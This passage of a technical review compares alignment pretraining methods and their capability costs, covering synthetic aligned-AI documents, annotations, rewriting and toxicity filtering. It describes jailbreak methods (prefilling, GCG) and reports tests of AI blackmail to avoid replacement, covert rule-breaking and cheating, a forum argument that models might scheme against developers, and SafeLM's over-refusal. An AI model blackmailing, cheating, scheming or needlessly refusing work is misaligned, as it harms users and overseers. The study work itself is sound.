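| Midtraining only | −2.1 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Final stage | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

When the documents were included throughout training, misaligned documents lowered the average almost as much as aligned ones, so only 1.3 points of the 4.6-point drop can be attributed to the aligned content. On PIQA, the two kinds of document gave nearly identical scores at every stage (55 and 54, 58 and 58, 63 and 63), so the drop on that benchmark had little to do with how the AI systems in the documents behaved.

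MMLU scores were 53 and 52 with late misaligned documents but 47 with late aligned documents, which suggests that the aligned content did some harm. But when Tice and colleagues added the same aligned documents late to the filtered corpus, MMLU stayed at 52.

The filtered models hardly lost anything on PIQA either, but GSM8K fell from 35 to 24 in the filtered model with documents throughout. A stable alignment tax should lower roughly the same scores each time, but here the affected scores differ between models. This suggests that much of the drop comes from variation between runs or sensitivity to the test format.

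Models trained on the aligned documents scored slightly lower than those trained on the misaligned ones at all three stages, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. If the content made no difference, three gaps in the same direction would still occur about one time in four. The aligned content may lower scores slightly, but these runs can't establish that.

Tice and colleagues call the capability loss minimal. Their results make a large and consistent loss unlikely, but they don't show that the loss is small. Suppose the average score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, which may be too low an estimate after fine-tuning. The upper confidence limit on the loss is then about 3.5 points for the final-stage model and 6.2 points for the model with documents throughout. Neither model would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, or even three.

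### Which of these models a developer would choose

Final-stage insertion gave a slightly higher capability average than midtraining-only insertion (47.4 against 47.1) and a much lower misalignment rate (15% against 24%) in post-trained models tested without a system prompt.

The headline result of 9% came from the model trained with the documents throughout, but that model isn't on the frontier. Adding the documents to the filtered corpus in a final stage gave a capability average of 47.7 and a misalignment rate of 12%, compared with 44.7 and 13%. The one-point difference in misalignment could easily be noise. The three-point difference in capability is less likely to be noise, though it also comes from single runs.

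Geodesic Research, which ran the experiment, has since moved away from full pretraining runs. It says it did so because midtraining worked well enough and allows experiments on larger open models, and because staff at leading AI companies advised that midtraining is easier to adopt. Minder and colleagues' evidence for starting early comes from a different kind of data, value reflections attached to web pages.

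### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

Tice and colleagues' post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the training of leading models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test that included it, on a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model.

After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on as many tokens of their misaligned ones. A third copy received neither. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the documents' effect.

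The three models scored about as well as expected for their size on the two capability tests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and CodeForces (competitive programming), with no significant differences. This is mildly reassuring because OpenAI mixed no other text into the extra stage (a stage share of 100%), which should reveal any harm from a late shift in distribution.

The tests could easily have missed a small loss, though. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may also have repaired damage to the skills these tests measure. Neither test covers everyday common sense or school science. The model that Tice and colleagues trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI had its largest losses in those two areas.

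The safety gain was smaller on tests that resembled the documents less. On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the aligned model did best and the misaligned model worst, as expected, but the gaps between the three models were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three behaved well more often.

OpenAI then ran seven tests in chat. They included tests of compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The aligned model did better on blackmail, and the misaligned model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

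Both models matched or beat the copy that skipped the extra stage. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. If so, the benefit comes from the topic, and choosing documents that show well-behaved AI adds little.

The last group of tests evaluated the models as agents. Some gave them a chance to break rules covertly, and others gave them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Results were mixed across individual tests, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

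OpenAI suggests that the gain may not have carried over because there were too few documents, they were the wrong kind, or they were added too late. It also suggests that training on stories about AI safety tests could teach a model to recognise such tests. The favourable results would then overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in ordinary use.

### Other evidence that the gain is fragile

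In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a task in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and midtrained the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They midtrained a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the charter model on examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable one. When the two choices later differed, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

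After 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) were changed to favour profit over the charter, the same midtrained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would probably have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The midtraining documents raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model, but neither model followed them reliably.

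Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Following a trading charter is very different from being honest or accepting shutdown, so these figures don't transfer directly. But they do make OpenAI's result seem less likely to be peculiar to one model.

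Geodesic Research likewise calls its own method "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production post-training. It says leading companies already use such techniques, and it is now studying which early training has effects that best persist through reinforcement learning.

### What a zero cost is worth

Documents that have no lasting effect on the finished model carry no alignment tax, but they also bring no benefit. OpenAI's agentic results are close to this case. The model trained with aligned documents performed about the same as the baseline on both capability and safety, so the documents did not improve the trade-off between the two, and the developer still has to pay to produce them and train on them.

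Such a result is also little evidence of whether a lasting gain would weaken other abilities. If reinforcement learning removed most of what the model learned from the documents, it could also have removed any interference with those abilities. Documents whose effects last through reinforcement learning might have lasting side effects or none, and an experiment in which the gain fades can't show which.

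Tice and colleagues' experiment is more informative here, despite its noisy capability scores. Their final-stage model gained about 20 points on the matched scenarios and lost about two on the capability average, and both figures come from the same finished model. The trade-off would look much worse if safety meant behaving well on long agentic tasks, which their small models could not attempt.

In a better experiment, the developer would add more documents, or change them, until the finished model improved on the safety test the developer cares about, and only then measure capability. OpenAI's 340 million tokens may be too few to produce that improvement. If its model trained on 3.4 trillion tokens or more, the documents made up at most 0.01% of the total, a hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues used throughout training.

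### The objection that models may become distrustful

Benchmarks would not reveal every possible cost. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that synthetic documents about well-behaved AI could make a capable model less safe. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and these documents describe events that no other source mentions. A sufficiently capable model might therefore recognise them as fabricated and conclude that its developers had tried to manipulate its beliefs about the world.

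The post compares this to familiar stories in which parents raise a child in a sheltered world and the child rebels on discovering the deception. A model that took on the child's character might scheme against its developers. The danger would appear only in models that understand their own situation well, so encouraging results from small models could be misleading. The post cites partial support from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that models can learn to treat reliable and unreliable documents differently.

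One reply points out that nobody has observed the effect. It argues that a model that starts out well disposed is less likely to resent its training than one whose values developers try to change later. It also cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues, in which a source's apparent reliability made little difference to what models learned from synthetic documents.

The post's author replies that the same study found implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic world knowledge. That study also used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion. More capable models might come to represent invented stories about AI differently from real reports, as current models already do with implausible facts.

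Another commenter doubts that a model would single out these documents, since developers use synthetic text for many purposes. To resent them, the model would have to understand its situation while reading them or remember them in detail later. The author thinks such detailed memory is possible, and sees an important difference between synthetic exercises, which teach a skill, and invented reports, which change what a model believes about the world. The author also concedes that the evidence for the whole argument is weak.

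Developers can state in the documents that they are synthetic and explain their purpose, a precaution that both sides support. This takes few tokens and removes the deception on which the argument depends. One commenter guesses that the documents would work just as well with such a label.

OpenAI's agentic tests are the closest to a direct check, because some of them measure covert rule-breaking. The model trained on aligned documents did no worse on average than the others. This counts slightly against the objection for a model of this size, though the documents had so little effect on these tests that any distrust might have faded too. A stronger test would be to train two versions of a more capable model on the documents, one with honest labels and one without, and compare how often each deceives its developers.

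## Annotating and rewriting web text: measured gains and costs

Adding a comment to a real web page doesn't require inventing events, so it gives a model less reason to suspect that its developers have deceived it. Four studies measured the effects of annotating and rewriting, all using models with at most 4 billion parameters.

### Tagging text by preference score

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of using preference scores in pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and writing Python that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. In the most successful method, conditional training, a tag precedes each segment, and the model learns to predict tags and text together:

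$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n), \qquad c^i = \begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *x<sup>i</sup>* is a segment, *R* is its score and *t* is a threshold. The model learns from all the text, good and bad. A developer who wants only good text starts the prompt with the good tag.

The other four methods were filtering out low-scoring documents, training the model to make bad segments less probable, and two ways of giving better segments more weight. Korbak and colleagues plotted every model on two axes. One was the average misalignment score of 4,096 samples the model wrote. The other was its distance from GPT-3, a much more capable model, estimated from *N* = 4,096 passages that GPT-3 wrote:

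$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(x_i)}.$$

Conditional training dominated the other four methods on toxicity and was on the frontier between alignment and capability for the other two goals. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Filtering also did well on alignment but reduced capability the most on two of the three goals.

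Distance from GPT-3 is a crude measure of capability because it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Results on direct tests were more mixed. Conditional training slightly beat ordinary training on Lambada, the word-prediction test. On HumanEval, the coding test, it did worse than ordinary training, and at least three of the other methods matched or beat it.

The tags may have contributed to that loss. One tag per 25-token sentence would make up about 4% of the text, compared with about 9% for one tag per ten-token line of code.

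### Rewriting unsafe web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined rewriting with several other changes to produce SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the high over-refusal rate. Their method has four steps:

1. **Filtering.** Classifiers score 600 billion tokens of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).
2. **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explains the sensitive material. One web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
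3. **Refusals and moral education.** Text with a score of 4 or 5 becomes a dialogue in which an assistant declines a harmful request. A language model then turns these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
4. **Harmfulness tags.** A special warning token appears at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length. When the finished model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam looks one token ahead and drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token.

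The rewritten text comes to more than 100 billion tokens. In later studies, Minder and colleagues put SafeLM's total training budget at about a trillion tokens, while *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 600 billion. If SafeLM trained on the rewritten text once, that text made up between 10% and 17% of its training, far above the 1% or so typical of added stories. But most of it replaces pages on the same subjects, so the model should lose less capability than it would if the replacement text were unrelated.

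Right after safety fine-tuning, every version of the model refused nearly all harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K's school mathematics, which weakened the refusals and revealed differences between the versions. The table shows attack success rates after that step, along with benchmark scores. Each row from the third onwards adds to the row above.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Average of nine benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
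|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 7.0% | 35.2% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 5.7% | 34.6% |
| + rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 33.0% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | – | – | – |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| + harmfulness tags | 8.4% | – | – | – |

Maini and colleagues claim that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no performance degradation on general tasks. But they report benchmark scores only for models up to the one with a 20.0% attack success rate, not for the tagged model that reached 8.4%. Adding tags is the step most likely to disturb ordinary prediction, because the tags interrupt passages at random points.

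The claim is mostly fair for the first three steps. Three of the nine benchmarks could hardly have fallen, because the baseline scored close to chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and solved very few GSM8K problems. The average on the other six was 55.3% with raw text and 55.4% with all the synthetic text.

The exceptions are mathematics and factual recall. The last model with benchmark scores solved about 30 fewer GSM8K problems than the baseline, a third of the baseline's total. That 2.3-point drop is well above the 0.4-point standard deviation that Madaan and colleagues found between runs of a larger model. Rephrasing alone had raised the score, so the refusals or the moral education seem more likely to have caused the drop. TriviaQA scores fell by about two points as soon as rephrased text was added, as would be expected if the rewriting model left out names and dates. Each recipe was run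 only once, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

Studies differ on over-refusal. Maini and colleagues found no increase on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 ordinary instructions, and 88.7% of its answers counted as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their own baseline. SafeLM declined to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly because it considered the style not "culturally appropriate". Post-training explains some of SafeLM's over-refusal, since Minder and colleagues roughly halved the rate by using their own fine-tuning data.

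Errors in the safety scores could be another cause. Minder and colleagues ran one of the SafeLM classifiers on their own corpus and had a stronger model check 975 documents with a score of 5. It confirmed fewer than 3% as severely harmful and classified 61% as harmless, including source code and chemical safety sheets. In Maini and colleagues' method, a safety sheet with that score is replaced by a refusal, so the model loses that knowledge and may learn to refuse. If a developer only annotates the sheet, the model can still learn from it.

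### Reflections in a tenth of the documents

Synthetic Persona Pretraining, which Minder and colleagues published in August 2026, adds reflections to documents without changing the original text. A language model reads part of a document and writes a short first-person reflection based on a constitution of 35 articles about matters such as honesty, harm and autonomy. The reflection goes into the document at a random point, after a marker for the assistant. The same marker later opens the assistant's turns in conversation, so that post-training can connect the assistant with the values in the reflections.

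Minder and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, of which 27.6 billion came from documents that the classifier rated harmful. They annotated all of these documents and an equal quantity of harmless text, together about 10% of all documents. The reflections they added average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the mixture. They trained a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, in the same way on 100 billion tokens.

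The reflections don't replace any text. Each document chosen for annotation gets its own window of 2,048 tokens, with 128 positions reserved for the reflection, which the baseline fills with padding. The baseline and the model with reflections throughout pretraining therefore train on the same documents in the same batches. Text after a reflection can't attend to it, and position numbers in that text continue as if the reflection were absent, so the model doesn't learn to continue a web page from a moral comment.

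This design fills almost a tenth of every model's positions with padding, a waste that doesn't show up in the comparison because the baseline has it too. The documents chosen for annotation average 1,041 tokens, so they fill only about half of each window, and these windows make up 19% of the total. Packing the documents more densely should recover most of the wasted positions.

Two other models received the reflections in midtraining. One had seen none before, and the other had seen them throughout pretraining. The loss in midtraining was computed only on the reflections, which kept the predicted tokens the same whether a model got the reflections early or late.

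At 3 billion parameters, adding reflections throughout pretraining raised the score on a test of the constitution from 55.2% to 66.7%. It also lowered the misalignment rate on AIRiskDilemmas, which the reflections never targeted, by 18.2 points, although the baseline did best on the dilemmas about resistance to human correction. At 1.7 billion parameters, the misalignment rate fell by only 2.2 points.

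Minder and colleagues also trained a smaller-scale model with short document summaries in place of the reflections, which is close to a neutral control. That model scored about the same as the baseline on the constitution test, so the gain came from the content of the reflections.

The jailbreak results depended much more on the answers used in fine-tuning than on the pretraining recipe. Minder and colleagues' usual fine-tuning data has answers in the same reflective style. When they used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead, attack success rates at the smaller scale rose from 14–19% to 35–44% across all five recipes, including the baseline. Average capability differed by at most 1.6 points between the two sets of answers.

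### The small drop after midtraining

Minder and colleagues tested knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and, after post-training, instruction following. They present the scores as bar charts and describe them as broadly similar across recipes, for base and post-trained models at both scales. They report a small drop in the midtraining variants at the larger scale but not at the smaller one. They suggest that the drop could be random variation, or that the model could be using some of its parameters to represent the persona, leaving fewer for facts.

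The capacity explanation doesn't easily account for the model with reflections throughout pretraining, which has to represent the same persona and scores higher on the constitution test, yet doesn't show the drop. The smaller model would not necessarily run out of capacity first, because it trained on only 59 tokens per parameter, against 167 for the larger one, and so had fewer facts to store.

Random variation is hard to rule out because each recipe was trained only once and the error bars leave out differences between seeds. Even if the standard deviation between runs were only 0.25 points, comparing single runs could reliably detect only losses of about one point or more. However, both of the larger midtraining models show the drop despite starting from different checkpoints, which is slight evidence for a common cause.

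A late shift in the data distribution could have caused the drop. At the larger scale, the midtraining stage took about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the stage it replaced, and the extra steps came from annotated documents on which the model learned only to write reflections. But the smaller models went through a stage with similar proportions and showed no drop, so this explanation is no better supported than the other two.

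EPFL DLAB, the laboratory behind the study, has released all the checkpoints, so further tests would not require new training. Anyone could measure bits per byte on the answers to see whether the drop affects facts, mathematics or everything, and could also test programming, which the published benchmarks don't cover.

### Over-refusal and the share of safety data in post-training

Over-refusal was similar for all five recipes at both scales, so the safety gains from the reflections did not come from refusing more. Minder and colleagues also tested whether more safety data in post-training would produce the same gains. They kept the total at 300,000 examples and raised the share of safety prompts from 0% to 60%.

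Raising the share of safety prompts in post-training to a few percent sharply reduced successful jailbreaks, but going beyond 5% helped only a little. Scores on the constitution test and AIRiskDilemmas hardly changed, and the models with reflections throughout pretraining stayed ahead on both tests at every share.

Safety prompts displace other data in post-training too. When they make up 60% of the mix, the number of general instructions falls from 300,000 to 120,000. Answers to safety prompts are also shorter, so the model learns from 23% fewer tokens. The sweep measured alignment, so it doesn't show how this affected helpfulness. Still, there is little reason to go far beyond 5% safety prompts to defend against jailbreaks.

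### A verdict every hundred words

In Safety Reflection Pretraining (June 2026), Li and colleagues use much shorter annotations and many more of them. They split each document into segments of up to 100 words, and after each segment a small classifier adds the verdict "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. An end-of-text token follows every unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop. The main models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

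These verdicts probably take up more of the mixture than Minder and colleagues' reflections. A 100-word segment is about 130 tokens, so if a verdict and its markers take three to eight tokens, they make up roughly 2% to 6% of the text. The model learns almost nothing about ordinary language from them, since nearly all the verdicts are "safe". If they count towards the 100 billion tokens, a 4% share raises the loss on ordinary text by only about 0.003 nats, according to the displacement formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

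Li and colleagues tested the models with two attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model comply. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Where the verdicts appear | Prefilling attack | GCG, AdvBench requests | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests |
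|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 64.2 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 22.4 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Both stages | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement does not require changing the pretraining data. Including verdicts in post-training alone lowered compliance under the prefilling attack by 46.5 points, and adding them to pretraining as well lowered it by another 10.2. A developer should weigh those 10.2 points against any capability lost in pretraining.

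Average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and common sense was 47.6% for the baseline and 46.8% with verdicts in both stages. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least 0.8 points about 40% of the time. But the upper confidence limit on the drop is 2.4 points, so a real drop is also possible. A variant whose verdicts also include a short hint about the next segment scored 48.8%, above the baseline. The hints came from a 20-billion-parameter model and may have been useful training text, or the differences among all three scores may be noise.

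The verdicts did not increase over-refusal. The share of ordinary instructions that received helpful answers rose from 93.7% to 96.0%, and scores for following precise instructions rose slightly. The six-test average does not include mathematics or code, where the models from Korbak et al. and Maini et al. showed their clearest losses.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. When the provider mixed a few safety examples into a user's harmful fine-tuning data and started every answer with the verdict marker, the model complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with 79.5% without these two measures.

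Li and colleagues also compared verdicts with rewriting in an invented medical world, where they controlled every fact that a 135-million-parameter model learned. Some questions asked which drug would cause a dangerous condition. The model trained on rewritten data answered 43% of these under a prefilling attack and 62% after harmless fine-tuning. The model trained with verdicts answered 7.6% and 2.2%, and it answered 75% of the harmless questions correctly. The rewritten text kept the link between drug and condition, which preserves the knowledge but also lets an attacker extract it.

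### The computing cost of annotations

Annotations add few training tokens, but generating them requires running a language model over the corpus. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate reflections for the larger scale, while pretraining one 3-billion-parameter model took 6,300. With the same total compute, they could have trained the baseline on about three times as much text. Li and colleagues report using about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens, while Minder and colleagues' training run on that many tokens took 790 on similar chips.

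Annotation takes a smaller share of total compute for larger models, because the compute needed to annotate a corpus doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it. For a model with 300 billion parameters and the same 500 billion tokens, the 13,000 hours of annotation would be about 2% of the training compute. A developer can also reuse the annotations in later runs. But in small experiments, a comparison that matches only training tokens leaves out annotation, which is the method's largest use of compute.

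### Comparison with added documents

| Study | Overall share | Tokens displaced | Safety gain | Capability change | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | About 4% for sentences, 9% for code (estimates) | The tags' share at most | Toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | Slight gain on Lambada, loss on HumanEval | One score per method |
| Maini and colleagues | 10–17% (estimate) | Mostly the pages it rewrites | Attack success from 38.8% to 20.0%, or 8.4% with tags | +0.1 points without tags, no scores with tags | One score per recipe |
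| Minder and colleagues | 0.55% | None (fills padding) | 18.2 points less misalignment, 11.5 points more on the constitution test | Broadly similar, small drop after midtraining | One seed per recipe |
| Li and colleagues | 2–6% (estimate) | 2–6 billion at most | Prefilling attack from 64.2% to 7.5%, mostly through post-training | −0.8 points | One score per recipe |

Annotation and rewriting seem to reduce capability less than adding documents does. The average changes reported here are within a point of zero, while Tice and colleagues' models lost between 1.9 and 4.6 points with about 1% or less added text. Displacement can't explain the difference between Tice and colleagues' results and Minder and colleagues', because neither study replaced ordinary pretraining text with alignment data.

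Much of the gap may come from how the researchers measured capability. Minder and colleagues scored some of the same multiple-choice tests without the chat format, which would have hidden the kind of formatting problems Tice and colleagues' models seemed to have. Minder's group also trained their baseline on matching batches instead of reusing an earlier checkpoint.

Some annotations may still interfere less with other abilities. Reflections and verdicts follow a marker, so the model can learn to produce them only where the marker appears and to treat the rest of the page as ordinary text. A story about a well-behaved AI has no such marker. This explanation is plausible, but no one has shown that the marker protects capability, and the existing results fit a difference in measurement at least as well as a difference in capability loss.

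A direct test would add the same values to the same corpus, in one arm as reflections inside documents and in another as separate documents of equal total length. A third arm would use neutral summaries. With identical post-training and several seeds per arm, comparing capability scores could show whether the form of the text affects capability.

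## Removing harmful text or keeping it: measured gains and costs

Adding alignment data raises a source's weight above zero, while removing harmful text lowers a source's weight towards zero. If harmful text has weight *k<sub>h</sub>* and a developer removes all of it, the weight of every other source *i* rises to

$$\frac{k_i}{1-k_h}.$$

Removing harmful text doesn't displace ordinary text, so displacement can't cause an alignment tax. But the model loses whatever it would have learned from the removed text, including the harmless parts. Removal can also make a model less safe, because a model trained on few insults may not recognise one.

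### Toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured several of these effects together. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages, and on the Pile, which combines 22 sources. They used Perspective API, an automatic scorer, to rate each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and removed every document above a threshold. For one further model, they used an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents. The table shows the C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

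| Documents removed | Text kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Generating toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |

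The strictest filter halved toxic generation. But it made the model worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on that task, and worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues caution that the loss in question answering may simply come from having less text. Their other experiments allow a rough check. Removing academic papers, biomedical papers or code from the Pile, each 13% to 19% of the corpus, changed question-answering performance by +0.2%, −1.2% and −0.1% respectively. The toxicity filter removed a similar share of C4 and lowered performance by 1.2%, matching the largest of those drops. Removing the lowest-quality 27% of C4 raised performance by 1.2%, so the kind of text matters at least as much as the amount. Toxic documents are often well written. In the Pile, books scored highest for toxicity and were also among the highest-scoring sources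 for quality.

### Raising the toxic share from 0 to 25%

Filtering changes both the amount of text and its toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind Safety Reflection Pretraining) avoided this problem by holding the clean text constant. The researchers trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two random seeds at each step.

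Li and colleagues added 4chan text to the other training data, so the models with more of it also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens. For MMLU, they instead compared checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens, so 4chan posts took the place of web pages. The toxicity columns below give Perspective API toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups.

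| 4chan share | MMLU accuracy | Mean of eight other benchmarks | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 52 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 31.5 | 52 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 32.1 | 51 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 32.4 | 51 | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 32.8 | 52 | 38.2 | 29.3 |
| 25% | 31.4 | 51 | – | – |

MMLU accuracy rose steadily until 4chan made up 20% of the training data, then fell. The rise is only 1.6 points in models that score little better than guessing, so it is weak evidence that models learn anything useful from 4chan. It is better evidence that replacing a fifth of the web text with 4chan posts did no great harm to this score. Among the other eight benchmarks, the largest change was in BoolQ, a reading test, where accuracy fell from 58% with clean data to 50% with 10% 4chan data but was 57% with 20%. Because accuracy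 recovered at the higher share, the drop is unlikely to be a real effect of the 4chan data.

The models also got better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share grew. Li and colleagues showed them four labelled examples and asked whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, and accuracy improved over the whole range. The models became more likely to write toxic text too. Before any post-training, their toxicity score was 41.4 with clean data and 49.5 with a 10% 4chan share.

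### A less entangled representation of toxicity

Li and colleagues explain the benefit of toxic data by how a network stores concepts. A model represents many features, such as "this text is toxic", as directions in its internal activations. It has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of feature *i* by its largest overlap with any other feature:

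$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for anatomy, say, then suppressing toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about anatomy.

In an experiment on a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, meaning their directions overlapped with those of other features. Their entanglement fell towards the level of the other features as their share of the data grew. If toxicity is a rare feature in a cleaned corpus, adding toxic text should give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model.

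The researchers trained a linear classifier on each attention head of the Olmo models to separate toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher when the pretraining data included 25% 4chan text than when it included none (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had very high accuracy. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not confirm it, because a classifier can become more accurate while the direction it uses still overlaps with other directions.

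### Toxicity after steering

Toxicity should be easier to suppress when the model represents it as a distinct direction. Li and colleagues tested this with inference-time intervention, or steering, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and measured the alignment tax by the loss on ordinary web text. RealToxicityPrompts, the second test in the table, contains opening phrases that tend to draw toxic continuations.

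| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
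| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model with weak steering is less toxic and has a lower loss than the clean model with medium or strong steering. The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 10% model with weak steering barely beats the clean model with medium steering on both measures. When the 10% model with medium steering is compared with the clean model with strong steering, neither is better on both measures. RealToxicityPrompts is probably the fairer test, because Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen to study which attention heads represent toxicity.

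Most of the increase in loss comes from steering. Adding the 4chan text raised loss by 0.02 nats, while strong steering raised it by 0.28 in the clean model and 0.61 in the 10% model. The larger increase in the 10% model fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which would predict less disruption at a given strength. But the 10% model needs much less steering to reach the same toxicity, so it still has the better trade-off between toxicity and loss.

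The 10% model also did better against jailbreaks, but this evidence is weaker. With strong steering, the GCG attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

### Why the best share moves

Every addition of 4chan text up to 20% made the base model's output more toxic. After steering, however, the model with 10% was the least toxic, and after supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. A developer who tests only base models would therefore choose no 4chan text.

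Adding toxic text to the pretraining data makes the model more likely to write such text, but also gives it a clearer representation of toxicity for post-training to target. At small shares, the second effect seems to matter more. Once the model represents toxicity well, further examples mostly make it more likely to write toxic text. When toxic text exceeds 10% of the data, toxicity after steering rises again, though it stays below that of the model trained without toxic text.

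The 10% figure shouldn't guide a real mixture, because it comes from small models trained on few tokens. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the share by experiment. Their toxic text also came only from 4chan, whose distinctive style could make it unusually easy to separate from other text. In an ordinary corpus, toxic text is scattered through novels, court reports and comment threads. About 5% of documents in the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Keeping toxic text may therefore only require leaving the corpus as it is, without adding anything from 4chan.

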